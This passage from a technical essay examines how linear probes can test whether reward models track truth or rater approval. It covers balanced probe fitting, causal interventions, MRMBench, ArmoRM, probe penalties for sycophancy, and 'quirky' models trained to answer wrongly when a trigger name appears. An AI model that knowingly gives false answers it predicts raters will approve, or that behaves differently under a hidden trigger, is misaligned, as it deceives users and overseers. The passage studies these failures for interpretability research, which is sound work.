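Liu and colleagues looked up descriptions of the ten strongest features and concluded that four concerned the correctness of a statement. One was described as "WRONG, untrue remarks", but the other three, about negation or disagreement, joking and fooling, and concluding or summarising, are less obviously about truth. The correct answer to a question about a misconception often denies something, so a negation feature could separate many of these pairs without any judgement of truth. Random directions did almost as well as the chosen ones, at 90.7%, so the information seems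 to be spread widely through the hidden state, and the named features explain only a little of the result.

A reward model built from such a chatbot will probably inherit much of this information, whatever its training labels recorded. A model of approval would also need it, because it has to represent that the capital is Canberra, or at least that Australians think so, to predict that most Australians will reject the Sydney answer. If the reward depends on shortcuts, the information may remain in the activations without affecting the score. A truth direction could therefore exist under the correctness, approval or shortcut reading. To choose between them, we need to know whether the network represents truth separately from expected approval, and whether the reward uses that representation.

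### Fitting one probe to truth and one to verdicts

The procedure starts with answers sorted by truth and approval, as in the test on conflict cases. Researchers fit one probe to the answer key and another to the raters' verdicts. The choice of answers matters a great deal because the two probes can be nearly identical when fit on ordinary data.

Suppose that a network represents whether raters will approve, along a direction a, and represents nothing about truth. In the invented proportions used earlier, raters approved of 90% of true answers and 20% of false ones. A difference-of-means probe for truth would then find

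m₊ − m₋ = (0.9 − 0.2)a = 0.7a.

This probe would appear to work, even though the network contains no representation of truth. It could classify 85% of the answers correctly because truth and approval coincide for 85% of them, but it would be wrong on every answer where they conflict.

If the network also represents truth along a direction t, the same calculation gives t + 0.7a, so the probe still mixes truth with approval. Using equal numbers of answers from the four groups fixes this. Raters then approve of half the true answers and half the false ones, so the approval terms cancel and the probe points along t. The same balancing removes t from the verdict probe. Researchers should also balance length, formatting and confidence.

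Both probes are then tested on new conflict cases, using questions that were not in either probe's training data. A convenient measure is the AUC for ranking true but unpopular answers above false but popular ones, which is near 1 if the probe tracks truth and near 0 if it tracks the raters' verdicts. If the truth probe scores near 1 and the verdict probe near 0, the network represents truth and the raters' verdicts separately. If a truth probe trained on ordinary answers does well on other ordinary answers but falls towards 0 on the conflict cases, it was detecting expected approval.

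### Control labels and the original model

A linear probe can succeed because it is flexible, even if the network doesn't represent the property. If each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a probe can generally fit any labels for up to 4,097 answers. Its accuracy on the examples used to fit it is therefore almost no evidence that the network represents the property.

Control labels, which the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, measure this flexibility. To apply them to truth, researchers could write each claim in several ways and use a coin toss to choose one label for all versions of that claim. They would train the probe on some versions and test it on the others. Because the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising which claim received which label. If it scores 90% on truth and 85% on the random labels, most of its success on truth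 could be memorisation. If it scores 55% on the random labels, the result for truth is much more convincing. The test has to reuse the claims from training, because no probe could predict random labels for new claims better than chance, and the control would always look reassuring.

Researchers should also fit the same kind of probe to the language model that the reward model started from. If the probe is equally accurate on both models, preference training added nothing that the probe can detect. If it is more accurate on the reward model, training probably strengthened the representation of truth. That result would still be compatible with the reward model predicting rater approval, because raters usually prefer true answers and a clearer representation of truth would help the model predict their choices.

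### Changing one score while holding the other fixed

So far the procedure shows only what the network represents. To find out what the reward depends on, researchers have to change the representation and measure whether the reward changes.

Let p_T be the truth probe and p_A the verdict probe, each scaled to length one. An answer's truth score is p_T·h and its verdict score is p_A·h, where h is the hidden state. The overlap between the probes is ρ = p_T·p_A. Unless ρ is zero, moving h along p_T also changes the verdict score, so it is unclear which change moved the reward. The following direction raises the truth score by 1 and leaves the verdict score alone:

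u_T = (p_T − ρp_A) / (1 − ρ²).

Swapping the two probes gives u_A, which raises only the verdict score. If the reward head is linear with weights w, adding u_T to the hidden state changes the reward by w·u_T.

Here is an example in which all the numbers are invented. The overlap ρ is 0.6, w·p_T is 0.5 and w·p_A is 0.8.

| Added to the hidden state | Change in truth score | Change in verdict score | Change in reward |
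|---|---|---|---|
| p_T | +1 | +0.6 | +0.50 |
| u_T | +1 | 0 | +0.03 |
| p_A | +0.6 | +1 | +0.80 |
| u_A | 0 | +1 | +0.78 |

Moving the hidden state along the truth probe raises the reward by 0.50, almost entirely because the verdict score rises too. With the verdict score held fixed, the same move raises the reward by only 0.03. The 0.50 increase alone therefore doesn't show that the reward model rewards truth.

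Now suppose that the hesitant Canberra answer has a truth score 2 points above the Sydney answer's, but a verdict score 1.5 points below it. If nothing else affects the reward, the difference between the two answers is

2 × 0.03 − 1.5 × 0.78 ≈ −1.1.

The model scores Sydney 1.1 points higher. It represents the truth perfectly well and hardly uses it.

Shifting the hidden state by much more than the natural gap between true and false answers can put the network in a state that no real text would produce, where its response means little. Researchers should also compare the effect with that of equally large shifts in random directions. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and the reward is linear in them, a random shift typically changes the reward about 1/64 as much as the most effective shift of the same size, so an effect of about that size is not evidence that the reward uses truth.

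At the final hidden state, this test covers only what the reward head reads directly. Truth could also affect the reward indirectly, if earlier layers represent that the capital is Canberra and later layers use this to predict what raters will choose. Researchers can test for this by changing the truth score in an earlier layer and letting the rest of the network run. If the reward rises, they can repeat the change while resetting the verdict score to its original value in the later layers. If the model predicts rater approval, the rise should then disappear, and even without the reset it should occur only on questions where raters can recognise the right answer. If the model estimates correctness, the reward should still rise with the reset, including on questions that raters get wrong.

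### Correctness ratings in MRMBench

The reward-model studies below are useful mostly because they show how easily a probe can measure something other than what its name suggests. None of them fits both a truth probe and an approval probe to the same reward model and compares the two on cases where truth and approval conflict.

The broadest survey is MRMBench, a benchmark that Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden state for each of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained the correctness classifier on about 13,000 answers and tested it on 1,038 new ones.

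The classifier's labels came from HelpSteer, whose raters scored each answer's correctness from 0 to 4. Huo and colleagues counted scores of 3 and 4 as correct and the rest as incorrect. A false answer would therefore be labeled correct if the rater believed it. The top score also required that the answer omit no necessary detail. The classifier thus predicts whether raters would call an answer correct, which makes it closer to a verdict probe than to a truth probe.

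Huo and colleagues compared reward models with chatbots that had not been trained as reward models. The classifier's accuracy on correctness was 69.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 72.7% for a Skywork reward model built on it. On harmlessness, its accuracy was 80.4% and 89.0%, respectively. Most of what the classifier could detect about correctness was therefore present before preference training. That training seems to have done more to clarify what counts as harmful.

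Even the 72.7% may be worse than giving every answer the same label. Three different reward models, built on Mistral, Gemma and OpenLLaMA, all scored exactly 74.5% on correctness, and the last two also had nearly identical scores on every other property. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers labelled every answer "correct", and that 74.5% of the test answers had that label. If so, only two of the reward models in the full results did better than labelling everything correct. Reporting AUC instead of raw accuracy would have revealed this problem.

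MRMBench also includes a method for identifying which properties a particular reward relied on. For each property, Huo and colleagues computed the centres of clusters of hidden states and measured how far a new answer's hidden state was from those centres. They interpret a small distance as a sign that the reward depended on that property. But distance measures only how similar the hidden states are, so an answer can be close to the "correct" cluster even if the reward head uses none of the features that distinguish that cluster from the others.

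The distances did help in selecting training data. When Huo and colleagues trained a chatbot only on answers close enough to a cluster, it beat the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number of answers at random. Unfamiliar answers probably get less reliable rewards, so this filter makes sense even if the reward doesn't depend on correctness.

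### ArmoRM's labelled outputs

ArmoRM produces 19 outputs, with labels such as helpfulness and correctness, and combines them into one reward using weights that depend on the prompt. Anyone can read the correctness output directly, without a probe, but each output learned to predict ratings, so it has the same limitation as the MRMBench classifier.

In an informal test on 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF, the correctness and helpfulness outputs ranked the answers in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A further test used pairs of answers from HelpSteer2, another collection of human ratings, that raters had scored very differently on one quality and similarly on the others. The verbosity output identified the more verbose answer 95% of the time, while the correctness output identified the answer with the higher correctness rating only about 65% of the time. The outputs evidently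 measure the qualities they are named after to some degree, but the correctness output is far from an accurate measure even of what raters consider correct.

ArmoRM also illustrates two technical traps. First, each output is a linear function of the final hidden state, so a linear probe fitted to predict that output from that hidden state will succeed because of the architecture, whether or not the model represents truth. Second, the weights for the 19 outputs point in nearly perpendicular directions, yet many of the outputs rise and fall together. This can happen because the hidden states of real answers tend to vary along several directions at once. Researchers who find that their truth and verdict probes are perpendicular therefore still have to check that the two probes' scores diverge on conflict cases.

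### A probe that recognised the author

The clearest example of a probe learning the wrong thing comes from reward models for images. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) froze Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both pictures and text, and trained a linear head on one of its intermediate layers to score a human-written caption above an altered copy. In a typical pair, "two brown horses beside a red fence" became "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The head is both a probe and a reward model, and they trained it without human preference labels.

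In one variant, the rejected caption was a chatbot's description of the same picture. People's captions, which the head was trained to prefer, presumably contain fewer invented objects. But on Multimodal RewardBench, the head picked the right answer from each pair only 36% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it chose among 16 captions written by a chatbot, it did worse than a random choice in all four tests. In one of them, 42% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, compared with 37% of random choices. Li and colleagues conclude that the head had learned to tell human authors from machines.

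Their analysis explains why this is hard to avoid. For each training pair, let d be the hidden state of the chosen caption minus that of the rejected one. In a simplified version of the training, with a fixed penalty λ on large weights and a constant β that scales the scores, the best direction satisfies

w = (β/λ) · average of σ(−β w·d) d.

The factor σ(−β w·d) is the probability that the head still ranks the pair wrongly. The probe is therefore a weighted average of the differences between chosen and rejected captions, with more weight on pairs that are more likely to be ranked wrongly. If chosen and rejected captions differ in authorship as well as accuracy, the average includes both differences. The same would happen to a truth probe if experts wrote the true answers and a chatbot wrote the false ones.

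Changing a single fact in a caption avoids most of this. Li and colleagues also tested whether their main probes had only learned to detect editing, using some edits that left the caption true. The probe on the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored the original higher 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a probe for accuracy. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored the original higher only 29% of the time, so something other than truth was affecting its scores. Length may be one factor. On one group of benchmark questions, the smaller model's scores fell as answers got longer while the larger model's rose, although both were trained with the same recipe.

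Two probes with similar accuracy had not necessarily learned the same thing either. Li and colleagues trained one probe on edits that a separate image-matching model could detect and another on edits that it couldn't. The probes scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 78.4% and 72.0% at recognising invented content on another benchmark. Researchers should therefore test a reward model probe on several kinds of falsehood before calling it a truth probe.

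### Subtracting a sycophancy probe

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, used a probe to change a reward model's scores. They trained it on just under 400 examples to distinguish sycophantic answers from others, using the reward model's own activations. They then subtracted its output S from the original reward R:

new reward = R − λS.

They chose λ so that, across different answers to the same request, the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

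When Papadatos and Freedman used only questions about opinions, their probe learned to flag any agreement with the user. They therefore added questions about whether a film review was positive or negative, and labelled an answer as sycophantic only if both the user and the answer were wrong. The probe reached 94% accuracy on held-out examples. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, found that classifiers struggled to tell agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one. The two results may be compatible, because the 94% figure covers all four of Papadatos and Freedman's datasets together, and in some of them recognising agreement is enough to get the label right.

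In a test of the new reward, a chatbot commented on poems after the user said whether they liked them. When best-of-N selection used the original reward from UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter model, the comments depended more on the user's opinion as N rose to 32. With the penalty, they depended on it less. This result is useful to developers, but it can't show why UltraRM favoured sycophantic answers, because subtracting the probe's output would lower those answers' scores even if the original reward had never used that direction.

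Results from a second reward model, Starling-RM, support the same point. Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences. Selecting comments with its original reward reduced sycophancy, and subtracting the probe's output reduced it further. Its activations evidently contained usable information about sycophancy even though the model didn't favour sycophantic comments. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may lack the bias because people didn't supply its labels, or because it was too small to learn the bias. The first explanation would fit the approval reading, though they note that the AI that produced the labels was itself inclined to sycophancy.

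To test whether the reward model uses the direction, removing it from the original reward, as Fein and colleagues did with theirs, is better than adding a penalty. An even better test would change the agreement score while holding the truth and verdict scores fixed.

### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

How far to trust any of these probes depends on whether a truth probe still works when the network's output differs from the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built an early test of this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). The models are old, but the design is still close to what is needed to test a reward model.

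They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In addition problems, for instance, a model given Bob's name accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 such models, one for each combination of eight language models and 12 sets of questions. They then fitted truth probes only on prompts that named Alice and tested them on prompts that named Bob. A probe would follow the mistakes only if it had learned to track the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth.

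In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful baseline that a probe recovered:

recovered share = (probe's AUC − untruthful baseline) / (truthful baseline − untruthful baseline).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap. Fitted only to easy questions, the probe still recovered 75% on hard ones, or an average AUC of about 0.79. Performance varied by subject, and the same method recovered only 40% on science questions.

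The experiment also shows that finding a truth direction in a model implies little about whether the model's output follows it. When Mallen and colleagues fitted probes with the correct labels, the probes recovered the truth from the final layer almost as well when the prompt contained Bob's name (AUC 0.862) as when it contained Alice's (0.867). The models still gave Bob's wrong answers when his name was in the prompt.

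This success may not carry over to reward models. Mallen and colleagues trained every network to give correct answers when the prompt contained one of the two names, which probably kept the relevant knowledge easy to read. A reward model has no such training, and its prompt contains no sign that raters are about to make a mistake. Random directions also separated true from false answers fairly often, once the researchers had used labelled examples to decide which end of the direction meant "true". A high AUC is therefore less surprising than it looks, and any similar test should include a random baseline.

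### Where truth probes disagree

The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers transferred best to Bob's prompts and that later layers were less predictable. Li and colleagues got their best results 4 to 12 layers below the top, but Huo and colleagues got the highest accuracy at the top layer. The difference may come from the tests, since Huo and colleagues tested on new answers of the same kind as the training data, while the other two groups tested on different kinds.

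A reward model's head usually computes the score from the final layer alone, and a truth direction found in a middle layer may no longer be present there. Researchers who find such a direction should trace it through the later layers before drawing conclusions about the reward.

It is also unclear whether a model's hidden states generally contain more information about correctness than its answers do. The quirky models suggest that they can, but those models had learned to give wrong answers. Li and colleagues' results with ordinary models are mixed. On one benchmark, their probe on the 8-billion-parameter model chose the better answer 68% of the time, while comparing the probabilities that the same model assigned to the two answers did so 54% of the time. But when they asked the 32-billion-parameter model to judge pairs of answers on another benchmark, it scored 64.6%, against 59.9% for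 the probe. Perhaps the model could reach judgements by reasoning that no single direction in its hidden states encoded. A probe's score is therefore not an upper limit on the information in the network, and probing is not reliably more accurate than asking the model directly.

Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, citing work by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann. A simple check is to reword and negate each claim. "Canberra is Australia's capital" and "Australia is governed from Canberra" should get similar truth scores. "Sydney is not Australia's capital" should also score high, although it names the wrong city and contains a negation. A probe that fails this check has probably learned a feature of the wording, so changing its direction would reveal little about how the reward model uses truth.

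### What each outcome would mean

Suppose both probes pass these checks, and researchers then change each score on conflict cases while holding the other fixed. The possible results bear on the three readings as follows.

| Result | Reading it favours | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The truth score moves the reward, even where raters miss the truth, and the verdict score hardly does | Correctness | The truth probe may also read a surface feature that the true answers share |
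| The verdict score moves the reward and the truth score hardly does | Approval | The verdict probe may read polish or length instead of expected approval |
| Neither score matters much, but the direction for length or confidence does | Shortcut | Raters may like the feature for its own sake |
| Both scores move the reward | A mixture | The average may hide questions on which only one of them matters |
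| The two probes can't be told apart on conflict cases | None | The set may contain too few conflict cases, or questions the network can't answer |

The approval and shortcut readings are the hardest to separate by probing. A probe fitted to raters' verdicts will use length if raters usually prefer long answers. That probe should therefore also be tested on long answers that raters dislike, such as one that repeats the same sentence five times. If its score stays high, it is tracking length. If its score and the reward both fall, the approval reading gains some support.

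The approval reading also implies a specific effect size. If raising the verdict score by 1 corresponds to an increase of 0.8 in the raters' log-odds, it should raise the reward by about 0.8. A much larger or smaller effect would be evidence that the reward doesn't accurately predict approval, even if the verdict score were the only thing that mattered.

### When the truth probe fails

A failed truth probe is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent truth. The network may not know the answers to those questions, in which case the result isn't evidence about questions it can answer. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, averaged over tokens when only one held the information, or used too few conflict cases. The network may also hold false beliefs. If it believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, that belief will count as a failure for a probe fitted to the answer key,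 even though the reward might still be an estimate of correctness.

The reward model may also represent truth in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, a hidden state could contain two numbers, each either +1 or −1, where one depends on the question, the other depends on the answer, and the answer is true exactly when they match. True answers have the values (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and false ones have (+1, −1) or (−1, +1). If all four are equally common, both groups average (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe detects no difference, and no straight line separates the groups. But the product of the two numbers is +1 for true answers and −1 for false ones, and a later layer could compute something equivalent.

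A probe's failure to find truth is more informative at the final hidden state if the reward head is linear. The reward is then w·h + b, so the head's weights are one direction that a truth probe could find. If the reward is reliably higher for the true answer on balanced conflict cases, that direction separates true answers from false ones, and a probe that missed it was badly fitted. So if a well-fitted probe with plenty of examples can't separate them, the reward can't either. That would be evidence against reading the reward as an estimate of correctness on those questions, provided the same network could answer them after training on correct labels.
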